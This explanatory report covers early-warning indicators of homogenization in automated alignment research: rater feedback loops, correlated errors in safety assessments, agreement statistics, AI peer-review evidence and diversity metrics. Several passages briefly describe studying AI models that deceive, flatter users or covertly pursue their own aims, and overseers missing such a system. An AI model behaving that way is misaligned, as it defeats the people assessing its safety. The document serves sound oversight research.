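# Measurable early-warning indicators of homogenization in automated alignment research

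## What is homogenization in automated alignment research, and how could it lock itself in?

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems behave as the people who build and use them intend. It covers everyday faults, such as a chatbot that flatters its user, and the harder problem of future systems that may be more capable than their overseers and whose aims nobody could check by reading their output. AI systems now do a growing part of this research. In automated alignment research, AI agents (programs built on a language model that can plan, run code and use tools) propose ideas, run experiments or write up results.

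Homogenization is a fall in the variety of questions, methods or judgements in a body of research, relative to a stated baseline. Some narrowing is normal, because researchers drop ideas that fail. Automated alignment research could also narrow through a feedback loop. Experts' opinions of AI-produced research may become training data for the next research agents, whose output may then shape what experts regard as good research. Each round could strengthen a slight preference, until researchers all view the problem the same way and nobody is left who would notice the narrowing.

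### What the agents do, and how anyone judges it

In *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, writes that during 2025 Claude took over writing almost all of the research code, standard jobs such as running evaluations, and most of the reading of model transcripts. By August 2026 agents were running whole projects. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known faults to fix in small models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Four agents first surveyed the literature. Five more then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly read the survey and a shared leaderboard, picked a method, wrote it up as a short paper, trained the model for about half an hour, received a score, and posted the result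 for the others. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven faults for which human researchers had submitted ideas, but the humans could not revise their ideas, and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts.

Other agents have studied how a weak model can supervise a strong one, as Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. Agents have also worked on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), for example, sets them 20 tasks in which they search more than 131,000 internal features of a Google model for the one that tracks a given concept. This work also happens outside large companies, and *automated alignment runs are hard to study* presents three case studies from the organisation Arcadia Impact.

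Chen and colleagues picked their ten faults partly because public benchmarks for them already existed. Much of alignment research has no such benchmarks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, places research tasks on a line from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task has a clear test, such as whether a proof holds. On a fuzzy task, reasonable experts may disagree, and for some fuzzy tasks human judgement is systematically wrong. Research on making AI more capable sits near the crisp end, because a team can train a model, measure it and try again. The equivalent test in alignment would be to deploy a system and see whether it does something harmful, which nobody can safely do with a powerful system. Researchers therefore study stand-ins (honesty tests, deliberately flawed small models, probes of internal activity)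 and argue about what the results imply. Bowkis and colleagues include judging whether a body of research is broad enough among the hard-to-supervise tasks, so the people best placed to spot homogenization would be relying on the least reliable kind of judgement.

### Four schools and one paper

When no test settles what is good, people rely on their assumptions. A school here means a group of researchers who share assumptions about what the alignment problem is and what counts as progress on it. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* maps dozens of research agendas, but four broad groupings are enough for this report.

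In iterative alignment, researchers train current models towards the wanted behaviour, measure what is still wrong and repeat. This approach assumes that progress is fairly smooth and that today's fixes will carry over. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside the model. Some want a complete account of the mechanism, while more pragmatic researchers want tools that help with a concrete safety problem now. Scalable oversight aims to extend human supervision to work that people cannot check unaided, for instance by having two AI systems debate in front of a judge, which relies on true claims being easier to defend than false ones. Agent foundations researchers seek a mathematical theory of goal-directed systems, and expect impossibility results and necessary conditions to come before any safe design.

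Suppose a paper reports a training method that closes 85% of the gap to a perfect score on deception benchmarks, the average Anthropic reports for its agents. A rater from iterative alignment would probably score it high, especially because the method also worked on a larger model. An interpretability researcher might ask whether the model had stopped deceiving or had only learned to pass the benchmarks, and mark the paper down if it didn't examine the model's internals. To someone in scalable oversight, the paper may seem to skip the hard part, since the benchmark already includes the right answers. A rater from agent foundations could find it competent but irrelevant. These ratings are inferred from each school's stated assumptions; nobody has collected actual ones. But the four raters could disagree without any of them being careless, and more data of the same kind would not settle the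 disagreement. *Disagreements about Alignment* makes the related point that the field should not expect such differences to resolve themselves without deliberate work on the underlying assumptions.

The schools also differ greatly in size. Arb Research estimates that iterative alignment has more than 500 full-time workers "in some sense", pragmatic interpretability has 30 to 60, and several theoretical agendas close to agent foundations have ten or fewer. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry, so the figures are rough, but the imbalance is too large for that to matter much.

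### The loop, step by step

In a hypothetical programme, AI agents submit 100 pieces of research a month, and twenty human experts, or raters, score them. Each submission goes to two raters at random, so each rater scores ten a month. Eight raters come from iterative alignment, six from interpretability, four from scalable oversight and two from agent foundations. The submissions initially divide among these fields in the same proportions, at 40, 30, 20 and 10 a month.

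Suppose every rater gives one extra point to work from their own school. A submission in iterative alignment gets at least one rater from its own school about 65% of the time, and one in agent foundations about 19%. The average bonus per rating is 0.4 points for iterative alignment and 0.1 for agent foundations, even when the work is equally good. The programme then fits a reward model, a model that learns from the ratings to score new outputs, and it absorbs the 0.3-point gap along with everything else the raters know. Next, the programme trains the agents on those scores. A common training method generates several candidates for the same request and reinforces those that beat the group's average, so a small, steady gap can tilt the output when the candidates are otherwise equal. Newcomers read the tilted output, and some of them later become raters, so iterative alignment's eight raters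 may become nine. Whether the tilt then grows or fades depends on whether each pass through this loop amplifies or shrinks it.

Rating, reward modelling and training on the scores already exist for research ideas in general. *TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) had two PhD researchers each rate 2,000 AI-generated ideas on a five-point scale, trained a separate reward model on each person's ratings, and used each model's scores to train a small idea generator. The reward models ordered pairs of unseen ideas as their own researcher did 77% and 80% of the time. When the researchers compared ideas from their own generators with ideas from GPT-4.1, they preferred their own in 19 and 17 of 30 pairs, too few to rule out chance. The ideas spanned many fields, and the work did not target alignment. Giving each researcher a separate model also works against homogenization, because nobody's taste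 is averaged away. The damage in the hypothetical programme comes from pooling the ratings of unequal schools, which the programme could choose not to do.

The nearest case in alignment is Ye and Benton (2026), *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write experiment plans for alignment projects, using about 300 proposals from two training programmes for safety researchers. A weaker model supplied the reward after learning to imitate written feedback from an "expert", Claude Opus 4.5, and was updated at intervals with fresh feedback. This reproduces most of the loop on a small scale, though with a model in place of the human expert. Training directly on the expert's scores raised them by 18 points, but further training led to mode collapse, in which a model's outputs narrow to a few patterns, so Ye and Benton cut the runs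 short. A research programme could therefore lose variety at the training step alone, before any human taste has shifted.

Human raters are expensive, so several projects do without fresh ratings. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), a model extracts grading criteria from existing papers because expert curation costs too much. *GUIDE* (2025) takes a model that advises on research ideas and rewards it for reproducing the spread of scores that human reviewers gave. *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026) scores proposals by how well they match later literature, and other projects have used citations as the reward. These methods may strengthen the feedback loop, because if agents write much of the later literature, rewarding proposals that resemble it reinforces the agents' own habits without a human rater to check them.

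As of December 2026, no laboratory appears to have reported training its research agents on human experts' ratings of alignment work. Chen and colleagues use benchmarks instead, and say this is part of what makes their setting comparatively safe. Leike's essay mentions training data for "research taste" only as something Anthropic could make if taste became the bottleneck. Benchmarks do not stop the existing literature from influencing agents, though. Chen and colleagues' agents began by reading it, and according to Anthropic they mostly converged on the methods it favours, with 98% of their proposals on sycophancy using one published technique.

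The rest of the loop is less certain. Agents do write papers that other agents read, but in Chen and colleagues' study this happened on an internal forum. AI-produced research may also change what human alignment experts value. This is a reasonable conjecture, but if it is false, the loop does not close through people.

### Why a narrow field is a safety problem

Homogenization matters more in alignment research than in a field like literary criticism because alignment research informs decisions about whether to deploy AI systems. Bowkis and colleagues build their argument around that decision. They consider a scenario in which each generation of AI agents helps produce an overall safety assessment for the next. The assessment draws on many studies to estimate the probability that the new system is covertly pursuing its own aims. Combining those studies requires knowing how correlated their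 errors are.

Their example is a set of ten papers, each giving some evidence that the next system is safe. The risk looks low if the findings are independent, but all ten papers may assume that one framework, the "persona selection model", is the right way to understand how AI agents behave. If that framework is wrong, they can all fail together. As an illustration with invented numbers, if each paper has a one-in-five chance of misleading its readers and the errors are independent, the probability that all ten mislead is about one in ten million. If the only source of error is a shared assumption with a one-in-five chance of being false, that probability rises to one in five. Each paper can be sound given the shared assumption, so a reviewer who checks them one at a time will not find the problem.

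Bowkis and colleagues name three sources of such links. Agents share weights, training data and reward models, and inherit the reward models' biases. Human reviewers share blind spots. The research process supplies shared methods and concepts. Human science also has the last two problems, but it has often recovered because later experiments exposed the mistake. In alignment, the mistake might be exposed only when a misaligned system is deployed, which is too late. The problem may also get worse once agents design the measures of success they optimize against, because a flaw in a widely used measure affects all the work that relies on it.

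The case so far rests on argument, and nobody has measured how correlated the errors in AI-produced alignment research are. Leike is more hopeful. He argues that people can read and understand the work of a human-level automated researcher, and that models can replicate the most interesting results many times. Replication removes chance errors, but it does much less to correct an assumption that every copy of the model shares. A reader raises this objection in a comment under Leike's essay, attributing the reliability of human science to groups that make different mistakes and criticize each other.

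Independent assumptions protect a safety assessment, but most indicators count something easier to see, such as topics or schools. These indicators can miss homogenization because a hundred papers on fifty topics can still rest on one framework.

### Putting a number on variety

The usual measure is Shannon entropy. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, describes the diversity of a community as, roughly, the average rarity of its members, and entropy is one way of making that exact. If a share $p_i$ of the submissions falls in category $i$, its rarity is $\ln(1/p_i)$, and the entropy is the average rarity over all submissions:

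$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Entropy is hard to interpret directly, so it helps to convert it into an effective number, $e^H$, which is the number of equally common categories that would give the same diversity. Four schools with 25 submissions each have an entropy of 1.39 and an effective number of 4. The hypothetical programme starts with 40, 30, 20 and 10 submissions, which gives an entropy of 1.28 and an effective number of 3.6. If iterative alignment later grows to 70 submissions and the other three schools supply 10 each, the entropy falls to 0.94 and the effective number to 2.6. A simple count of schools would miss this change because all four are still present.

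Whether 2.6 is alarming depends on the baseline, the value the indicator would take without the suspected homogenization. The baseline here is a range around 3.6 rather than 4, because the programme's schools never had equal shares and chance moves the figure from month to month. If the underlying shares stayed constant and each month's 100 submissions were a random draw from them, the effective number would usually fall between about 3.3 and 3.9. A value of 2.6 therefore needs an explanation beyond the chance variation that could produce a month at 3.4.

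The effective number also depends on how submissions are categorized. If the 70 submissions in iterative alignment split evenly among seven training methods, counting each method as a category alongside the other three schools gives ten categories of ten submissions each and an effective number of 10. The same hundred submissions scored 2.6 when iterative alignment was a single category. Rios-Sialer argues that diversity has meaning only relative to a stated context. In practice, this means an effective number needs to be reported with its list of categories and a baseline computed on the same list.

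### A trend and a state

The drop from 3.6 to 2.6 shows homogenization, a trend, whereas lock-in is a state in which one approach dominates and contrary evidence or ordinary effort no longer dislodges it. Either can occur without the other. A fashion can narrow a field for two years and then pass. A field that locked in long ago may show no trend because it has no variety left to lose, so an indicator that tracks only declines would miss it.

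Distinguishing a narrow field from a locked-in one requires an intervention. Suppose the organizers of the hypothetical programme pay for 20 extra agent foundations submissions a month for half a year. If raters find some of the work good and agent foundations keeps part of its gain in share after the money stops, the field was narrow but could still change. If its share drops straight back, that is some evidence of lock-in, though the work may have been poor.

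Nineteenth-century physics is an example of the milder condition. Bowkis and colleagues recall that physicists widely accepted the aether, a supposed medium for light waves, without good evidence. They were nearly unanimous and wrong, but the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 could still dislodge the idea, because physicists could run an experiment and interpret the result. In the hypothetical programme, two of the twenty raters are able to judge work in agent foundations. If both leave and nobody with their training replaces them, the reward model will receive no more ratings from anyone who knows that work well, and anyone who later wanted to revive it would first have to train new judges.

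## Is falling disagreement among expert raters a warning?

Two raters score every submission in the hypothetical programme, so the organizers already have the data for the warning sign that is easiest to measure. If the experts' tastes were converging, their scores would match more often. But a fall in overall disagreement is weak evidence of convergence, because expert judgement is noisy and agreement can rise for harmless reasons. A fall in disagreement between schools of thought is better evidence, although nobody appears to have tracked it in alignment research. The evidence below comes from peer review at machine-learning conferences and scientific journals, where experts also score work that no simple test can evaluate.

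### Raw disagreement, kappa and alpha

Raw disagreement is the share of submissions on which two raters reach different verdicts, and raw agreement is the share on which they reach the same one. Suppose the raters can only approve or reject each submission. In one period of 100 submissions, both raters approve 40, both reject 40 and they split on 20, so raw agreement is 0.80. In a later period, both approve 85, both reject 5 and they split on 10. Raw agreement has risen to 0.90, and the raters seem to be converging.

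Some of this agreement would occur even if the raters gave their verdicts at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each rater kept the same approval rate but ignored the content. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the splits fall evenly in both directions, each rater approves half the submissions in the earlier period and 90% in the later one. Chance agreement in the earlier period is then $0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.50$, and kappa is $0.30/0.50 = 0.60$. In the later period, chance agreement rises to $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$, and kappa falls to $0.08/0.18 = 0.44$.

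Raw agreement rose and kappa fell because the submissions became more alike. Nearly all now pass, which leaves few clear failures for the raters to agree on. Raw disagreement halved, from 20 submissions to 10, but the disagreement expected by chance fell further, from 50 to 18. We can't tell from these counts whether the work got better or the raters got more lenient. Readers would reach opposite conclusions about whether the raters were converging depending on which measure they saw, so the organizers should report both, along with the approval rate.

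Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to a wider range of data. It is $1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same submission and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between random pairs of ratings from the whole pool. It works with any number of raters, with missing ratings and with numerical scores. For numerical scores, analysts often square the differences, so a difference of four points counts sixteen times as much as a difference of one. Alpha suits the programme better than kappa, which Cohen designed for a fixed pair of raters, because the programme's pairs of raters change with every submission. Like kappa, alpha falls between the two periods above, from 0.60 to 0.45.

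### The disagreement between schools

All three statistics squeeze every source of disagreement into one number. Splitting the variance of the scores into parts is more informative. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, did this for about 6,000 review scores from NeurIPS 2014, a large machine-learning conference that they had chaired. They treated the score that reviewer $j$ gave to paper $i$ as a sum of three terms:

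$$y_{ij} = f_i + b_j + \epsilon_{ij}$$

Here $f_i$ is the quality on which all reviewers agree, $b_j$ is the reviewer's habitual harshness or generosity, and $\epsilon_{ij}$ is the reviewer's own opinion of the paper. On a ten-point scale, their variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27, respectively. Excluding $b_j$, about half of the remaining variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers did not share.

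For the purposes of spotting homogenization, that last term mixes two very different things. A reviewer may have misread a proof, or may belong to a school that thinks the whole question is the wrong one. Adding a term for the school separates them:

$$y_{ij} = f_i + b_j + g_{i,s(j)} + \epsilon_{ij}$$

Here $s(j)$ is the rater's school, and $g_{i,s(j)}$ is how far that school as a whole departs from the common view of the submission. For the earlier paper on deception benchmarks that divided the four schools, $g$ would be positive for iterative alignment and negative for agent foundations. The term $\epsilon_{ij}$ is residual noise.

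The organizers can estimate the school part by subtracting each rater's habitual harshness and then comparing pairs of raters. Suppose the school part has a variance of 0.4 and the remaining noise has a variance of 0.8 (both numbers are invented). Two raters from the same school differ only through noise, so their average squared difference is $2 \times 0.8 = 1.6$. For raters from different schools, it is $2 \times (0.4 + 0.8) = 2.4$. Half the gap between these two figures is 0.4, the variance of the school part. The table shows what happens if a clearer scoring guide halves the noise, or if the schools converge instead.

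| Situation | Same-school pairs | Different-school pairs | School part |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1.6 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| Clearer scoring guide | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Schools converge | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 |

Disagreement between raters from different schools falls from 2.4 to 1.6 in both cases, and only a comparison with same-school pairs distinguishes the two. Residual noise is mostly error, so a programme loses nothing by reducing it. The disagreement that comes from differences between schools is worth watching because it reflects the separate assumptions that keep the errors in a safety assessment from all pointing the same way.

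The calculation requires knowing who gave each rating, so it can't be done with anonymous ratings. The same problem arises with reward models. Each rater's school label must also stay fixed. If a rater from agent foundations gradually adopts the outlook of iterative alignment and the organizers relabel that person, the remaining schools will look as far apart as before. The organizers should therefore record each rater's school once, at the start.

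Random assignment also yields too little data on the smallest school. The programme's twenty raters form 190 possible pairs, of which 50 are from the same school, so about 26 of each month's 100 submissions would go to same-school pairs. The two raters from agent foundations would score the same submission only about once every two months. The later discussion of timing covers how many ratings a monitor needs.

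### How noisy ordinary review is

Two experiments at NeurIPS give a baseline for expert disagreement. In 2014, the organizers sent 166 papers through two independent committees, which reached different decisions on 43, for a kappa of about 0.33. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger repeat of the experiment in 2021. The committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23%, where random decisions at the same acceptance rate would have produced 35%. Kappa was about 0.34, almost the same as in 2014, even though the conference had grown more than fivefold. In both years, one committee rejected about half the papers that the other accepted.

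In 2021, the two committees reached opposite decisions on 24 papers even though the members of each committee agreed unanimously. This is a reason not to read much into agreement within a single panel, since a few raters may agree by chance or because they persuaded one another.

These experiments are expensive, so Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, estimated the same quantity from public scores for 36,113 submissions to ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, between 2017 and 2025. Paper quality accounted for 38–58% of the variance in scores, depending on the year, with no clear trend. Huang estimates that a fresh set of reviewers would change 20–25% of decisions. The method is approximate. With four reviewers per paper, it gave 21.9% disagreement, compared with 26.6% in the 2021 experiment. The public data also don't identify reviewers, so the noise includes differences in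 harshness and school of thought as well as error.

Huang's simulations also give a rough idea of how much accept-or-reject disagreement changes with the share of variance due to quality. Cutting that share from 38% to 20% raised disagreement by less than four points, to 25.6%, while raising it to 70% lowered disagreement to 11.5%. Counting split decisions could therefore miss a moderate change in how much reviewers' judgments have in common, but would probably catch a large move towards agreement.

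In *APRES*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present a system that scores and rewrites papers, and argue that language models can reduce this noise in peer review while humans keep the final say. Greater consistency would help authors whose careers depend on the draw of reviewers, but consistent decisions can still be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that accept papers according to the number of references, which would agree perfectly but choose badly. They add that, since reviewers will make some errors anyway, variation may stop the same type of paper from losing out every time. The split into parts suggests a compromise of reducing the residual noise as far as possible while leaving the school part alone.

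### What AI assistance does to agreement

AI reviewers resemble one another more than human reviewers do. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) compared human and AI reviews from ICLR 2026. They converted all 75,800 reviews into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's content and style. A detector had labelled 21% of the reviews as fully AI-generated. Among reviews of different papers, these had an average similarity of 0.486, slightly above the 0.467 for the rest. The difference was much larger when they had AI systems review 60 of the papers from scratch. Two AI reviews of the same paper had a similarity of 0.882, compared with 0.811 for two human reviews. Claude's reviews of more than a fifth of the papers included the same stock question about how the method handles some case.

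The AI reviewers' scores followed a similar pattern, correlating at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. As a rough comparison, Huang infers from the 2021 NeurIPS experiment that two human reviewers' scores would correlate at about 0.26 to 0.32. The AI reviewers thus agreed with each other more than people do, but largely about something other than what the human reviewers were responding to.

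Two reviewers can use similar wording without making the same point, so *Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, November 2026) counted the criticisms themselves. A language model listed the separate problems each review raised, then grouped those that a single fix would answer. Overlap is the number of problems two reviews share, divided by the number in the shorter list. At ICLR, overlap rose from 12.0% in the 2026 edition to 21.3% in the 2027 edition, whose reviews are already public. Reviewers listed as many problems as before, but a third review added 5.46 problems that the first two had not raised, down from 6.12.

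Gusev links part of this rise to AI use. A detector flagged 63% of the reviews for the 2027 edition as AI-written or AI-edited. In the two latest editions, two flagged reviews overlapped by 4.5 percentage points more than two unflagged reviews of the same paper. Having a model rewrite old human reviews from an outline of their points raised overlap by only 0.9 percentage points, so style explains little of the gap. But the comparison does not establish that AI use caused the gap, because reviewers who use AI may differ in other ways from those who don't. Overlap between unflagged reviews also rose, from 10.8% to 14.5%. Gusev speculates that some reviewers take points from an AI system and rewrite them in their own words, which no text detector could identify.

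The strongest design is a randomized trial at ICML 2026, a third large machine-learning conference, reported in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026). Some reviewers were banned from using AI, while others could use it to understand papers and polish their text but not to judge the work. The organizers randomly moved 1,686 papers whose authors had accepted AI use to the ban and compared them with 15,191 that stayed under the permissive policy. They also randomly assigned 1,920 willing reviewers to one of the two policies, which gave 940 papers with at least one review from each group.

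Scores were nearly the same under both policies, averaging 3.31 under the ban and 3.32 under the permissive policy on a six-point scale. Acceptance rates were 27.0% and 26.5%, respectively. Within the 940 papers, scores differed by 0.002 points, and the data rule out a shift of more than about 0.07 in either direction. Reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5–7% longer.

The trial is less reassuring about homogenization than it looks, partly because many reviewers broke the rules. Of those under the ban who answered a survey, 22.5% said they had used AI, and 36.5% of the permissive group admitted to at least one forbidden use. A detector classed 48% of the reviews from the randomly banned reviewers as human-written, against 35% from the others, so the trial compared heavy AI use with somewhat heavier use. More importantly, Kim and colleagues compared average scores and did not measure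 agreement between reviewers. Two groups can have the same average score even if reviewers in one disagree much more. The organizers could check for a difference in agreement by comparing how much scores for the same paper vary in each of the two randomized sets of papers.

A panel with a single AI reviewer may lose little diversity. According to *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which covers reviews of papers in the Nature family of journals, two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same target 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two humans. An AI and a human overlapped much less than two AIs did, so replacing one human with an AI barely reduced the panel's diversity. Diversity falls more when several raters rely on similar systems.

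Falling disagreement could also come from training, as work on reviewer models suggests. *ScholarPeer* (2026) measured the diversity of repeated reviews at 0.43 for human committees and 0.31 for its own multi-agent system, but only 0.01–0.02 for models fine-tuned to write reviews. In *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers* (2026), training a reviewer model on AI-written reviews concentrated its ratings and made its reviews more alike. Models that had already been trained on such reviews once were more susceptible when AI-written reviews returned to the training data. The experiments covered two rounds and one family of models, and their diversity measure may partly reflect style.

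### Why criticisms can converge while scores do not

Both effects appear to have occurred at ICML 2026. The choice of policy made no difference to scores, but Gusev finds that overlap in criticisms of accepted papers rose from 8.4% in 2025 to 11.6% in 2026. The conference also changed its review form between those years, so AI use is not the only possible cause. Still, there are good reasons to expect the text of reviews to change without a matching change in scores.

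The simplest explanation is that people often use AI for the text and choose the score themselves. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial at ICLR 2025 in which the writers of nearly 19,000 reviews were sent AI feedback. The feedback asked them to make vague comments specific, pointed to passages they had overlooked and flagged rude remarks. Of those who received it, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the control group, and the revised reviews grew by 80 words on average. The feedback system never received the scores, and its designers built it not to suggest new points, so a tool like this can change the text of a review with little direct influence on the score.

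A score also conveys much less than a list of criticisms. Two reviewers who both complain about a missing experiment may score the paper differently because one considers the flaw fatal and the other trivial, while two reviewers with no criticisms in common may both give it a 5. If reviewers start to repeat the same criticisms, their scores can stay as scattered as before, because they still disagree about how much each problem matters.

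AI assistance may also narrow the range of scores without making reviewers agree about which papers are better. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, found that AI-assisted reviews at ICLR in 2024 and 2025 gave more middling scores. On human-written papers, the standard deviation of scores was 1.55 for AI-assisted reviews and 1.74 for unassisted ones. When GPT-4o wrote the whole review, it scored almost every paper between 6 and 7, whatever its quality, though people who used AI partly corrected for this. Raters who give only 6s and 7s can never differ by more than a point, so raw disagreement falls. But if they cannot tell good papers from bad, alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, will be close to zero.

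Scores alone are therefore a poor early indicator of convergence in the programme. The organizers should also collect short written reasons and count how many distinct problems each extra rater adds. In the peer-review data, this count changed when average scores did not. It is unknown whether it would change before scores do in alignment research.

### Harmless reasons for agreement to rise

Clearer criteria make raters agree because the raters are answering the same question. ICLR's 2023 review form had a separate field on clarity, quality, novelty and reproducibility. When Gusev deleted that field from the reviews and repeated the analysis, overlap fell by 1.1 points. Deleting a different field from the 2024 reviews changed it by only 0.2 points. The 2027 form newly asks for "critical" strengths and weaknesses, which may have steered reviewers towards the same main problems. Gusev's tests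 do not isolate the effect of this wording, so it could account for some of the jump to 21.3%. It is less likely to explain the gap between flagged and unflagged reviews, because both groups used the same form.

Changing the rating scale can have a similar effect. Huang found that in 2020, when ICLR used only four possible scores, all the reviewers of a paper gave the same score 23.7% of the time, compared with 4.7–13.1% in other years. To check for both problems, some raters can use the old form on the same submissions after every change. If only the new form produces more agreement, the form is responsible.

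Discussion is another common cause, since raters who see each other's scores tend to move closer together. Huang cites a study of ICLR in which disagreement fell by 9–10% after reviewers read the authors' replies and discussed the papers. Raters sometimes change a score to correct a mistake and sometimes to defer to others, but the final scores look the same either way. For most years, ICLR's public records keep only the final scores, so the two can't be told apart afterwards. The programme can avoid this problem by locking each rater's first score before any discussion and computing the indicator from those scores.

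Rater turnover can change agreement without anyone changing their mind. Suppose the two raters from agent foundations leave the programme and two from iterative alignment replace them. With the invented variances used above, the average squared difference across all pairs falls from 2.19 to 2.12, or about 3%. That is far too small to notice amid ordinary noise, even though the programme has lost an entire school. The estimated school part does not change, because the three remaining schools are as far apart as before. Recomputing the indicator for raters who were present in both periods shows whether individuals have changed their minds. It has to be reported with a count of the raters in each school, because otherwise the most serious loss, that of an entire school, would go undetected.

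The submissions themselves may also have changed. Better work gives raters less to argue about, and the mix of papers can shift unintentionally. Huang found that disagreement between simulated two-person committees at ICLR rose by 0.62 points a year, but including withdrawn papers removed about two-thirds of the rise. Weak papers, on which committees easily agree, had become more likely to be withdrawn before a decision. A programme whose agents stopped submitting obviously bad work could see the same rise in disagreement even if its raters hadn't changed.

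The best check on this is an archived set, a fixed collection of old research proposals that experts rate again at intervals. Because the proposals stay the same, a change in their ratings cannot come from a change in the agents' output. The organizers might choose 60 proposals from before the programme began, spread across the four schools and including some that the schools originally disagreed about. They would then add a few to each month's workload, unmarked and with the original form. If the schools come to agree on new submissions but still disagree about the archived ones, the output has probably changed. If they also come to agree on the archived ones, the raters' judgement has probably changed.

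Raters may remember a proposal from the archived set or know how the idea turned out, and after a few years the proposal may look dated. Giving each proposal only to raters who have not seen it solves the memory problem, but changes in who does the rating can then affect agreement again, so the organizers should report returning and new raters separately. A reference panel whose members avoid AI-produced research would help to show whether exposure to that research caused a shift. Even then, the experts may have come to agree because good new evidence persuaded them, and no agreement statistic can distinguish that from persuasion by repetition.

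## How can a narrowing of research topics be measured?

To find out whether research is narrowing, the organizers of the hypothetical programme can check how many different questions the agents are working on. They can label each submission with a topic and count the labels, or they can convert each submission into an embedding vector, as in the comparison of ICLR reviews, and measure how far apart the vectors are. Labeling takes more work than measuring distances, but the results are easier to check. Much of the published evidence of homogenization in AI output relies on distances, but they need a careful baseline and can rise when nobody has had a new idea. No published study appears to track either measure in alignment research, so the evidence below comes from AI-generated ideas in other sciences and from short pieces of creative writing.

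### Counting labelled topics

A person or a language model reads each submission and assigns it a topic, such as "sycophancy" or "debate with a weak judge". The organizers then use each topic's share of submissions to calculate the effective number of topics, as they did for the four schools. Anyone can read a submission and dispute its label, which isn't possible with a vector.

The result depends on counting rules that are easy to overlook. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label 750 AI-written metaphors about time by what they compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them, and the effective number of comparisons was 6.23. But 132 responses offered several metaphors, and each one counted. Among the 617 responses that gave one metaphor, the effective number was 1.86. An agent that ends each paper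 with a list of possible applications could inflate a topic count in the same way, so the organizers might allow one main topic per submission.

Topic counts also do not measure how different the topics are. A programme that studies sycophancy in chatbots and sycophancy in tutoring software gets the same score as one that studies sycophancy and decision theory, if both split their work between the two topics in the same proportions. The count also does not change if all the work on sycophancy narrows towards one question, because that work is still labelled "sycophancy".

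### Measuring distances between texts

An embedding model places texts with similar content close together, so the organizers don't need a list of topics. If each submission's vector $\mathbf{e}_i$ has length 1, the cosine similarity of two submissions is $\mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{e}_j$. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Cosine distance is 1 minus the similarity, and the simplest measure of breadth averages it over all pairs of $n$ submissions:

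$$B = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} (1 - \mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{e}_j)$$

Rao's quadratic entropy is nearly the same average, except that it also pairs each submission with itself:

$$Q = \frac{1}{n^2} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} d_{ij}$$

The distance $d_{ij}$ can be defined in any way. If it is 0 for two submissions with the same label and 1 otherwise, $Q$ is the chance that two random draws have different labels. For the programme's schools, that chance falls from 0.70 to 0.48 when iterative alignment grows from 40 submissions to 70.

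With cosine distance, if every agent contributes equally, $Q$ for the whole pool is the average $Q$ within each agent's work plus the spread between the agents' average positions. In Schaeffer and colleagues' test of 15 models, the pooled value was 0.341, of which 0.191 came from variation within models and 0.150 from differences between them. Separating the two parts is useful because a programme whose agents each repeat themselves on different questions needs a different remedy from one whose agents all cover the same ground.

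Effective rank measures how many directions the vectors spread in. Analysts divide the total variance of the vectors among perpendicular directions. If $q_k$ is the share that lies along direction $k$, then

$$R = \exp\left(-\sum_k q_k \ln q_k\right)$$

This is the effective number again, with directions in place of topics. Three invented pools of 100 submissions show what each measure misses.

| Pool | Effective number of topics | Mean cosine distance | Effective rank |
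|---|---|---|---|
| Two topics, with 50 almost identical submissions on each | 2 | 0.45 | 1 |
| 100 topics, all equally far apart | 100 | 0.45 | 99 |
| 100 small variations on one topic | 1 | 0.05 | 99 |

Two camps of submissions can have the same mean distance as a hundred separate topics. Effective rank ignores how far apart the submissions are, so it can be as high for a hundred small variations on one topic as for a hundred different topics. For example, of the twelve subjects for metaphors that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, time had the least diverse metaphors by mean distance within each model but the second most diverse by effective rank. Nearly all of them were about rivers, but the small differences between them pointed in many directions.

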